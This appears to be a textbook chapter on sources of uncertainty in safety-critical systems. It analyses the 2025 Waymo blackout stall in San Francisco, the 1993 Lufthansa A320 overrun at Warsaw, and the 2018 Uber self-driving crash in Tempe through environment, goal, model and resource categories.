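A small team can support a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 cars share 20 remote assistants and each request takes one minute to answer, so the team can handle 1,200 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request every two hours, or 400 an hour across the fleet. The requests have unrelated causes, such as a double-parked van on one street and a burst pipe on another, so they arrive at scattered times. About seven arrive in an average minute, and chance alone would almost never produce more than 20.

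Once the lights go out, each moving car sends three requests an hour. With all 800 cars moving, that makes 2,400 an hour, twice what the team can answer, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no further requests, so the queue stops growing when 400 cars are waiting and the other 400 are sending a total of 1,200 requests an hour. Half the fleet is then stopped in the road, although every car has followed its instructions. The team answers 20 requests a minute, so each car waits about 20 minutes.

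The company in this example could hire more than 20 extra assistants, or it could change the software so that cars send fewer requests. If each car sent one request an hour, the total would fall to 800, which the original team could handle.

Requests are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together. An average over ordinary days does not show that requests can become correlated, because on those days they are close to independent. This is probably why the confirmation checks seemed a sensible precaution for so long. In a small outage, a few cars wait for a few seconds, and the only visible effect is extra caution.

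The figures in this example only illustrate the mechanism, because Waymo declined at the March hearing to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. It also did not explain why the surge came at about 5 pm, although some signals had been dark since noon. The sun sets at about that time in San Francisco in late December, so one guess is that unlit junctions were harder to interpret after dark.

Other problems may have made the delays worse. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some requests or replies may have been slow to get through. Waymo's explanation mentions only the volume of requests. A passenger interviewed by Transport Topics (2025) thought the many people crossing without working traffic lights had confused his car. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noticed in pictures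 of the event that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car that an assistant has cleared to proceed may stay stuck until somebody moves the car in front, and a system that handles each request separately cannot put the requests in the right order.

### Separating the environment from the resources

The environment uncertainty was about how many traffic signals would fail together, how long they would be out, and what drivers and pedestrians would do around them. The resource uncertainty was about how long a car would have to wait for an answer from the remote staff.

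A large, unexpected outage and a shortage of remote staff can each occur without the other. With unlimited remote staff, the outage would have been just as large and surprising, but few cars would have stood waiting for confirmation. An operator can also run short of staff while every traffic light works. SFMTA describes an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline over four hours without an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. Different staff may handle the hotline and the requests from cars, but Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to first responders.

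Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, saw mainly a resource problem. He told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The trouble did surface in operations, but its source was in the environment, since the blackout produced the demand that the staff could not meet. Waymo needed to consider both causes, because they suggest different remedies, a larger team for the staffing problem and better information about the grid for the blackout.

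The boundary with the internal model is less clear because it moved during the afternoon. Before the fire, nobody knew that this outage was coming or how far it would spread. By about 3 pm, Waymo knew that the power had failed at its own facilities, but cars on the road were still reaching dark traffic signals with little or no information about the wider blackout. The company therefore had important information that was missing from the cars' representation of the city, which counts as model uncertainty under the rule used here. Before the fire, engineers could only have planned for outages of unknown size, but from mid-afternoon they could have told the cars about this one if they had built a way to do so.

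### The operational design domain

Engineers try to limit environment uncertainty by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work safely. For a robotaxi, these include the geographic area, road type and weather, the examples given in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Manufacturers have had to submit the domain to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) since 2018, when California's first rules for driverless testing took effect.

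A domain makes testing manageable. If it excludes snow, nobody has to show that the cars can drive in snow, but they must be kept off the road when it falls. Engineers can test each condition on the list, but they cannot test whether the list is complete, because they cannot write a test for a condition nobody has thought of. A successful drive shows only that the car coped with the conditions on that drive.

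Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent produce 1,048,576 combinations, and a company will test only a small fraction of them. A thorough list for San Francisco could have included traffic lights without power, heavy traffic, crowds in the road and weak phone reception, and the robotaxis could have passed a separate test for each without anyone having tested all four together.

A longer list would also miss the number of cars waiting for remote help if it considered only one car at a time. That number is a property of the fleet, and it determines how long a car stopped at a dark junction will block it. The car's own surroundings are much the same whether ten other cars are waiting or four hundred. It is natural to describe a domain by what surrounds one car, much as accident investigators usually have a single vehicle to explain, as they did when an Uber test car struck a pedestrian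 in Tempe in 2018.

San Francisco had another example on the evening of July 4, 2026, when heavy traffic stranded Waymo cars until they ran out of power and had to be towed, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Adding "city-wide blackout" to the list in January would not have covered this case.

### What a clean record can show: the rule of three

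If nobody can prove the list complete, an operator might still point to a long period in which nothing outside it happened. A simple statistical result shows how much such a record is worth. Suppose that an event has the same unknown probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability that it never happens is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this expression equal to 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

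p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n.

If a fleet has operated for 1,000 days without a city-wide outage, the bound on the outage rate is 3/1,000, or 0.003 a day, which is about 1.1 a year. Nearly three years without an outage are therefore compatible with a rate of about one a year, although the bound does not mean that such a rate is likely. At 0.003 outages a day, a fleet would have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 1,000 days without one. Lowering the bound to one outage in ten years would require about 11,000 days, or 30 years, without an outage.

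In its blog post, Waymo cited over 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving. If an event that affects cars one at a time, such as misreading a certain sign, never occurred in 100 million miles, that would be strong evidence that its rate is below about three per 100 million miles. But a blackout affects every car in the area at once, so 800 cars on the road for one day provide only one trial of a city-wide outage. Adding cars increases the miles driven each day, but not the number of days on which an outage could occur.

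The rule also uses only the fleet's own record, which is far shorter than the history of San Francisco's electricity supply. A CPUC account describes a fire at PG&E's Mission Substation that cut off more than 100,000 customers across the city on 20 December 2003, exactly 22 years before the outage that stopped the cars. The utility's history would have been a better guide to the risk than 1,000 uneventful days of driving.

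### Whether Waymo should have foreseen it

The 2003 fire makes it harder to class this case as environment uncertainty. Power cuts are foreseeable, and that fire had caused one of nearly this size in the same city in the same week of the year. On this view, Waymo failed to write down a requirement that the fleet should cope with a blackout, so the gap was in what people had asked the system to do rather than in Waymo's knowledge of its surroundings. SFMTA similarly argues to the regulator that everybody knows widespread power failures and earthquakes will happen, and that operators should have to plan for them whether companies call them edge cases or novel challenges. Waymo called the outage "a novel challenge".

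Both descriptions are partly right. The engineers knew that signals would sometimes go dark, since they had written a rule for dark signals and seen it work, but they did not know how many would fail at once, how long the failure would last, or how many requests would follow. This was scenario uncertainty, as defined earlier. The engineers could have listed outages of different sizes but had little basis for assigning them probabilities. A requirement to "handle power cuts" would not have helped much, because the existing design arguably met it.

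The defence has a limit. Earlier blackouts had cut power to nearly as many customers, but none of that size had involved more than 800 driverless cars. Waymo knew how many cars it had, so it could have multiplied that number by a plausible rate of requests and compared the result with the capacity of its staff, as in the example above. It could also have written a requirement that did not depend on the size of the outage, for instance that a car must look for somewhere to pull over after waiting two minutes for an answer, or that the service must stop taking bookings when the average wait passes a set limit. Such requirements limit the harm from an event without anyone having to predict its size.

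The extent of the outage was an uncertainty in the environment, but the missing fallback was a gap in the requirements that a careful company could have closed. Koopman argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that if a company responds poorly to a blackout, regulators should demand some proof that it can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure.

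### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo's repairs dealt mostly with the number of requests. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the missing context and reduces the need for confirmation. The company also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. The alert is useful partly because it responds to growing demand even if nobody predicted the size of the outage. But it would miss a surge with a different cause, because it counts only requests about signals. At the March hearing, Waymo also described a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first and extra training for hotline staff, but it would not tell the city's supervisors when it would increase its capacity to respond.

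In April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules, which it summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When emergency officials close an area, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The department can now also restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it operates; previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. The department had published its first draft in August 2024, before the blackout, so the blackout did not prompt all of these changes.

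The 30-second limit applies to people who contact the company. Neither the DMV's summary nor the legislature's overview includes a similar limit on how long a car may wait for remote confirmation, the delay that started the December failure. A new rule also requires companies to report every "immobilization", but according to the California State Assembly paper, the term covers only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive away. Over 96% of the 1,593 stops would fall outside that definition, although the separate CPUC definition does capture them. The reports must record whether several cars from the same company were immobilised at the same time, so regulators will be able to see some correlated failures.

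The legislature then went further with Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It requires companies to provide local technicians who can help at the scene and to tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure. Cities will be able to penalise a company whose car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. Most of these duties begin only in July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

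Regulators have both widened and narrowed the conditions in which the cars may operate. In August 2026 the CPUC approved an expansion of the service in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and its extension to Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In November the DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). Barring the cars from one type of road is a quick remedy when the danger is confined to that type of road. But a blackout can reach any street in the city, so the operator also needs a plan for cars that are already out when the power fails.

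## Goals: when an airliner counts as landed, Warsaw 1993

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. Two of the 70 people on board died and 51 were seriously injured. The aircraft, an Airbus A320, was in working order. But for nine seconds after its first wheels touched the runway, it did not meet the conditions its designers had set for being "on the ground". Until it did, the pilots could not use the ground spoilers or the reverse thrust that should have slowed it down.

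### The approach and the landing

The official account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994). The captain in the left seat was flying, and he had not flown for 90 days. A second captain, in the right seat, was in command and was checking him.

The control tower reported a 25 km/h wind from ahead and to the right. Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots in such conditions if the runway was long enough, so the crew aimed for about 150 knots instead of the usual 130.

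But a weather front was crossing the airport, and the wind had changed. According to the recorder data in the copy of the report published by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the aircraft had a tailwind of 25 knots during the approach and 18 knots at touchdown. The tailwind limit for landing was 10 knots. New wind measurements reached the tower late, but the crew's instruments displayed the wind and a ground speed well above the airspeed. The pilots talked about the change in the wind and continued the landing.

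At 50 feet, the aircraft was flying at 159 knots, nearly 30 knots above normal, and it floated a long way before touching down. The pilot had banked slightly to the right against the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

| Time (UTC) | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | Right main wheels touch at a ground speed of 170 knots (315 km/h) |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | Nose wheel touches |
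| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | Pilots select full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | Left main landing gear registers contact |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | Ground spoilers fully extend |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | Reverse thrust reaches full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 15:34:22 | 2,890 m | Aircraft hits the bank |

The commission concluded that when the right wheels touched the runway, the pilots wrongly believed the aircraft was fully down. The pilots tried to brake when they could still have taken off again and made another approach. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, but added that the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual had contributed. For example, the manual let pilots add 20 knots for windshear but gave them no way to calculate how much more runway they would need.

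### The conditions for being "on the ground"

An A320 has three ways to slow down on a runway, and the commission set out the conditions for each:

- **Ground spoilers** are panels on top of the wings that rise to destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Once selected, they extend if the shock absorbers (struts) on both main landing gears compress, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. They also extend if the wheels on both main gears turn faster than the equivalent of 72 knots.
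- **Thrust reversers** direct the engines' air forwards. They deploy only if both main struts compress.
- **Wheel brakes** need neither condition, but the wheels must be turning at more than 80% of a reference speed that a computer calculates.

The pilots could not override the locks on the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency.

These descriptions are less certain than they look. Elsewhere in its report, the commission says the wheel brakes depended on the 72-knot threshold, and that they began to work about four seconds after the left gear registered contact. Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, rewrote the flight manual's description of the braking system in a formal notation and found ambiguities and omissions in it.

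The spoilers would have removed the wings' lift and pressed the wheels onto the runway, but at high speed the strut condition for releasing them could not be met until much of that lift had already gone. *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) calculates that at 152 knots the wings still carried 51.5 tonnes of an aircraft weighing about 59. That left 7.3 tonnes on the wheels, while the two struts together needed 12.6. Even in a level landing, the spoilers would have been delayed about four seconds while the speed fell to 143 knots, and the bank to the right made the delay longer. Clive Leyman, a visiting professor of aeronautics in London with earlier connections to Airbus, estimated some of the aerodynamic values from experience.

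### Two safety goals in conflict

The locks had to ensure that the spoilers and reversers never deployed in flight and always deployed on landing. These two goals are compatible in principle, but they conflict in practice because no sensor can detect a landing as such. Designers have to choose something a sensor can measure, and a choice that releases the devices sooner after touchdown also makes it easier for them to deploy when the aircraft is still flying or about to fly again.

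If one compressed strut had been enough, the devices would have been available at Warsaw after 770 metres. According to Leyman, the larger Airbus A330 and A340 needed one main landing gear and the nose gear on the ground, which would have made the devices available after 1,028 metres. The A320 needed both main struts compressed, so the pilots had to wait until 1,525 metres. The advantage of this stricter rule is that the devices stay locked when an aircraft bounces on one wheel, and a single faulty switch cannot release the reversers. The automatic trim of the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, could act on the reading of one sensor.

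Lauda Air flight 004 shows why it was so important to prevent thrust reversers from deploying in flight. On 26 May 1991, a reverser on a Boeing 767 deployed during the climb from Bangkok towards Vienna. The pilots lost control, the aircraft broke up, and all 223 people on board died. Late deployment on landing only lengthens the landing roll, which does no harm on most runways. The Lauda accident would have made any proposal to loosen a lock against in-flight deployment harder to defend, though it probably did not inspire the lock on the Warsaw aircraft, which Airbus had built in 1990.

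Doubt about what counts as landed can also cause trouble when an aircraft takes off again. On 8 April 2022, the crew of an A320 landing at Copenhagen selected reverse thrust, then decided to take off and try the landing again. The left landing gear bounced, and the two engine computers checked at slightly different moments whether the aircraft was on the ground. Airbus explained that one reverser therefore stayed open, and an automatic protection held that engine at idle. AeroInside's *TAP A320 at Copenhagen on Apr 8th 2022, reverser opened on TOGA* reports that the aircraft flew very low over buildings.

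Regulators have to balance the same goals. Smith and Takahashi (2016) argue in *Improved Field Performance through Regulatory Changes to Enable Speed Scheduled Reverse Thrust* that the American certification rules, including the one on reversers, prescribe procedures and capabilities so closely that they discourage safer designs.

### A formula for locating the error

Requirements engineers study what a system should do before anyone decides how to build it. One of their formulas helps to locate the error at Warsaw. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the framework behind it in 1997 in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, and Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it as the Zave–Jackson validation formula:

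S, K ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition that people want to be true in the world. S is the specification, which describes what the machine must do, referring only to things the machine can sense or control. K is domain knowledge, the facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so R must follow logically from S and K, with no further facts about the world.

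In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) writes E for the environment instead of K and illustrates the formula with a lift. The customer wants the lift to stop at a floor. The machine cannot observe the lift's position directly, but it can read a sensor and switch off the motor. This is enough because the sensor comes on when the rising lift is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the lift travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. It therefore stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the lift travelled 20 inches instead, the machine would still meet its specification, but the passengers would face a step of nearly a foot.

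The formula applies to the A320's reversers as follows:

| | No deployment in flight | Deployment on landing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement (R) | The reversers never deploy while the aircraft is flying | The reversers deploy promptly once the aircraft has landed and the pilots have selected them |
| Specification (S) | Keep the reversers locked unless both main struts compress | Deploy the reversers when the pilots have selected them and both main struts compress |
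| Domain knowledge (K) | In flight, the two struts are never both compressed | Once the aircraft has landed, both struts compress almost at once |
| At Warsaw | K was true and the goal was met | The answer depends on what "landed" means |

If "landed" means that the first wheels have touched the runway, the requirement was sound, but the assumption that both struts compress almost at once was false for nine seconds. The error is then in K, an assumption about the world, so the case belongs under the model. Engineers knew about lift, crosswinds and wet runways, but the assumption did not account for their combined effects.

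If "landed" means that both struts have compressed, K is true by definition and the reversers worked as required. The aircraft still ran off the runway, so the error must then be in the requirement. The commission uses the term in much this way when it describes the strut loads and wheel speeds as the "on ground" conditions. A textbook extract, O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, likewise treats the control system as free of errors and working to its specification.

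Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, recommends checking for the two kinds of error separately. Developers should ask whether they have found and understood all the relevant requirements, and then ask the same about the relevant facts of the setting. To illustrate a misunderstood fact, he describes a password system that works in an office but fails in a care home, where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them.

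### A gap in the goal or a false assumption

Leyman's analysis supports the view that the error was in the model. He argues that the worn tyres aquaplaned, sliding on a film of water, along the whole landing roll. This would have kept the wheels from turning fast enough to release the spoilers. On this reading, the designers wrongly assumed that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it moves along a runway. The reversers had no wheel-speed condition, but the spoilers could have helped them indirectly by pressing the aircraft down until both struts compressed.

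The argument depends on a detail that Leyman and the commission disagree about. Leyman says the logic required only one main wheel to be on the ground and turning at 72 knots, while the commission says the wheels on both sides had to reach that speed. If the commission is right and the left wheels were in the air, better grip on the right would not have released the spoilers. But the switch that signalled contact closed only when the strut compressed, so the left wheels may have been touching the runway too lightly to close it.

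A second assumption was about how fast pilots would fly the approach. Leyman calculated that the logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots for windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left only 3 in gusty weather.

Leyman also calculated where the aircraft would have stopped if one thing at a time had been different:

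| Change | Calculated stopping point, from the start of the runway |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Braking starts once one main gear and the nose gear are down | 2,745 m |
| Normal grip for a wet runway, with the same delay in braking | 2,910 m |
| Tailwind of 10 knots | 2,955 m |
| Speed at 50 feet limited to 20 knots above normal | 2,700 m |

With the different definition of "landed", the aircraft would have stopped on the runway with about 55 metres to spare. Leyman's discussion gives a more comfortable 2,510 metres, but in his table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning. Better grip would have prevented the accident only if it had also shortened the delay, as Leyman believes it would have. He concludes that it is not worth trying to single out one cause.

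These distances show how the accident could have been avoided, but not whether the designers had the wrong goal or the wrong facts. A better test is whether measurements alone could have resolved the uncertainty. Airbus could have corrected a false assumption by measuring the load on each strut in fast landings on a flooded runway. But its engineers would still have had to decide, without a test to settle it, whether one wheel on the runway counts as landed and how much risk of deployment in flight to accept in order to stop sooner. Airbus made one choice for the A320 and another for the A330 and A340.

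The case therefore belongs mainly under goals, with the assumptions about wheels and approach speeds as further errors in the model. The original design requirement could change this classification, but the commission's description of the braking system gives only the conditions for deployment, not the requirement behind them. If Airbus had required, for example, that reverse thrust be available within two seconds of the first wheel touching down, the goal would have been clear and the fault would have been in the assumption about the struts.

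Other systems depend on equally vague words. Bencomo, Cabot and colleagues (2024) call this vagueness specification uncertainty, and ask what counts as a pedestrian for a self-driving car and whether the car must detect one when frost covers its windscreen. The objectives people give AI agents can be vague in the same way.

### What changed after the accident

The commission asked Airbus to study whether, in an emergency, pilots could override the locks on the spoilers and reversers, and whether the reversers could use more engine power. It asked for corrections to the manual's landing distances to cover approaches flown faster because of windshear. It also told the Polish authorities to bring their weather reporting up to the international standard and to describe the earth bank in the official guide to the airport.

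An override would have given the decision to the pilots, who had the best view of the situation. But it would also have let them deploy the reversers by mistake in flight, and at Warsaw they had a false impression of which wheels were down.

Leyman reports two changes, though he had heard of them only through informal contacts. One was that Lufthansa temporarily recommended landing with less than full flap in extreme weather. Flaps extend from the wings to give more lift at low speed, and with less lift the struts would compress sooner. The recommendation therefore made the designers' assumption more likely to hold, without changing the software.

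Airbus changed the logic so that the aircraft loses part of its lift immediately on touchdown but can still take off again safely if it bounces. This eases the conflict between the goals, because the software no longer has to treat the aircraft as either fully landed or still flying. Even a light touchdown reduces lift, which puts more weight on the wheels and helps meet the conditions for full braking.

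### Recording uncertain goals before a system is built

Engineers can look for such gaps at the design stage by drawing a goal model, a diagram that breaks a general goal into smaller goals and then into tasks. Some links mean that the system must achieve all of the smaller goals, and others mean that any one is enough. *Taming Uncertainty in the Assurance Process of Self-Adaptive Systems* adds marks to the diagram for what the designers do not yet know.

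The example is a set of sensors that a patient wears. The system's main goal is to detect an emergency, so it has to monitor and analyse the patient's vital signs. Separate tasks collect data on blood oxygen, heart rate, temperature and blood pressure. Each basic task has symbols for its reliability, its energy use and how often it runs, which have no values until the working system can measure them. Other symbols show whether each sensor is available, and a task labelled X stands for a sensor that nobody has chosen yet.

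A program turns the diagram into formulas. If either of two sensors is enough and their reliabilities are p₁ and p₂, the chance that at least one works is

p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂

With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, the result is 0.98. If the less reliable sensor becomes unavailable, the result falls to 0.9. The designers can therefore see how each unknown affects the goal before they build anything, and the finished system can fill in the values as it runs.

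The researchers tested this by flooding the system's central hub with messages from simulated extra patients. The target was 90% reliability, give or take two percentage points. A controller that relied on fixed estimates drifted away from the target, while one that used the formulas with measured values stayed within the range. On average, the second controller's reliability was 2.66 times closer to the target.

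The test shows that the method handles unknown numbers well, but it would not have exposed the problem at Warsaw. The researchers represent uncertainty about goals by how often each task runs, which leaves out conflicts and vague terms. They define "emergency" using an expert's table, in which a temperature above 41 degrees, for instance, counts as high risk. If that threshold is wrong for a particular patient, the system can meet its 90% target and still miss the emergency.

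A goal model for the A320 would have needed a mark on the word "landed" showing that its meaning was open, and a link showing that prompt braking conflicted with the ban on deployment in flight. It would also have needed a question for someone at Airbus about how long the reversers may stay locked after the first wheel touches the runway.

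## Model: the Uber test car that struck a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away, and tracked her until the car hit her. But the software's model did not account for somebody crossing the road where she did, and it kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way.

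The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the inattention of the operator, an Uber employee in the driver's seat who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Contributing factors included Uber's weak safety procedures, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and the state's light oversight. The software recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip.

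### The last six seconds

The car was travelling north in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the highest speed Uber allowed in these tests. The road was dry and had street lighting. The woman was walking across the road from the driver's left to right, at a place without a marked crossing. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path. Most of the classifications came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

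| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
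| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency and began a one-second period in which it was designed not to brake. When that period ended, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had already slowed somewhat for a right turn at the next junction when it hit the woman at 39 mph.

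### How the predicted path came out wrong

The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, the record of where it had been. The goal depended on the object's class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

One error was that the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing. It could predict from such a person's observed speed that they would cross the road, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman the car struck as one.

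Another error was that the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its class changed. Suppose the pedestrian was walking to the right at 1.4 metres per second. Two positions recorded half a second apart would show that she had moved 0.7 metres. At that speed, she would move another 3.5 metres in the next 2.5 seconds, which is about the width of a lane and enough to bring her from the left lane into the path of the car. But after each change of class the software had only one position, which was not enough to calculate her movement, so it predicted that she would stay where she was.

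The errors reinforced each other. Even when the class stayed the same long enough for the software to build up a little history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the lane. It therefore alternated between wrongly predicting that the pedestrian would stand still and wrongly predicting that she would move parallel to the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was already partly in the car's lane, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

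People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross the road outside crosswalks. Its operator training covered this, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians during tests. The software's representation of the road still left them out, so the case belongs in the model category.

The NTSB is less clear about why the software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian. One passage says this was because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design did not consider such pedestrians. Another says the software could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would cross there, and attributes the misclassification to the general difficulty of identifying objects. If the first passage is right, the design's omission also caused the misclassification, so even more of the failure belongs under the model.

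### Errors outside the model

The unstable classification was a function uncertainty, because the developers could not be sure how their perception system would classify a person pushing a bicycle. A more stable classifier would have helped, but only if it had settled on the right class. If it had consistently classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, the system would probably have kept predicting that she would ride along the left lane.

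The delay in braking came from a conflict between two of Uber's goals, avoiding collisions and avoiding violent braking for hazards that did not exist. Real emergencies are rare, so by Bayes' rule most alarms from even a good detector will be false. Uber's software therefore waited one second whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s³. During that second the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her that the delay had begun. If the collision was still unavoidable within those limits, the software slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

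A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the wait began. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its build-up to 5 m/s³, so braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. Immediate braking within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, and immediate braking under that limit would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.

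A correct prediction would have made a bigger difference. The car could stop from 44.6 mph in about 42 metres within the original limits. At 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the left lane, the car had about 48 metres left. If the software had predicted that the object would cross, the car could have stopped in time under the same braking rules. This is the best reason for treating Tempe mainly as a failure of the internal model.

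The uncertainty in the environment was when and where somebody would step into the road. The NTSB found a high level of methamphetamine in the woman's blood and thought it might have affected her judgement, which no car could have detected. More research into Tempe's roads would not have removed this uncertainty, but Uber could have restricted its test conditions further. It excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but not darkness. After the crash it limited its tests to 25 mph, at which the car can stop in about 16 metres under the original braking limits.

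| Location | What was uncertain | Remedy | Probable effect at Tempe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | When and where somebody would cross | Test at 25 mph | The stopping distance falls from about 42 to 16 metres |
| Goals | How many false alarms to accept in order to brake sooner | Brake at once, even if only to soften the impact | Impact at about 35 mph, or 23 mph with the later limits |
| Model | Whether a pedestrian would cross away from a crossing | Add crossing as a possible goal for pedestrians | None by itself, unless the software also classifies her as a pedestrian |
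| Model | Where an object is heading after its class changes | Keep the tracking history | Probably a correct path in time to stop, depending on how much weight the class's goal still has |
| Functions | Which class the software would assign | Improve the classifier | A correct path is possible if the class stays "pedestrian" |
| Resources | Whether the operator would be watching | Put a second operator in the car and monitor both | Probably 2 to 4 seconds in which somebody could react |

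Uber made most of these changes. It then simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. The result is limited evidence because Uber was testing its own software on a crash it had already studied. The new version also combined several changes, so the simulation does not show which were necessary.

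Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system while Uber's software was driving, because both sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, hardly earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. But it could brake harder, and slowing the car gave the woman time to get past. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

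After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of Uber's radars, and they worked out which system should have priority. The Volvo system then stayed on during tests.

### The operator, the company and the regulators

Burton uses the crash to argue that engineers need to look beyond the technical system. He places three more layers above the technical failure: human factors, management and governance.

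The human failure is the best documented. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It described her distraction as typical of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Complacency grows as automation becomes more reliable, so fixing half of the software's faults might have left the operator even less prepared for the rest.

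Uber had made it harder for anyone to notice the problem. In the autumn of 2017 it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to test more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, even though the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber had no safety division and no manager working full-time on the risks of testing on public roads.

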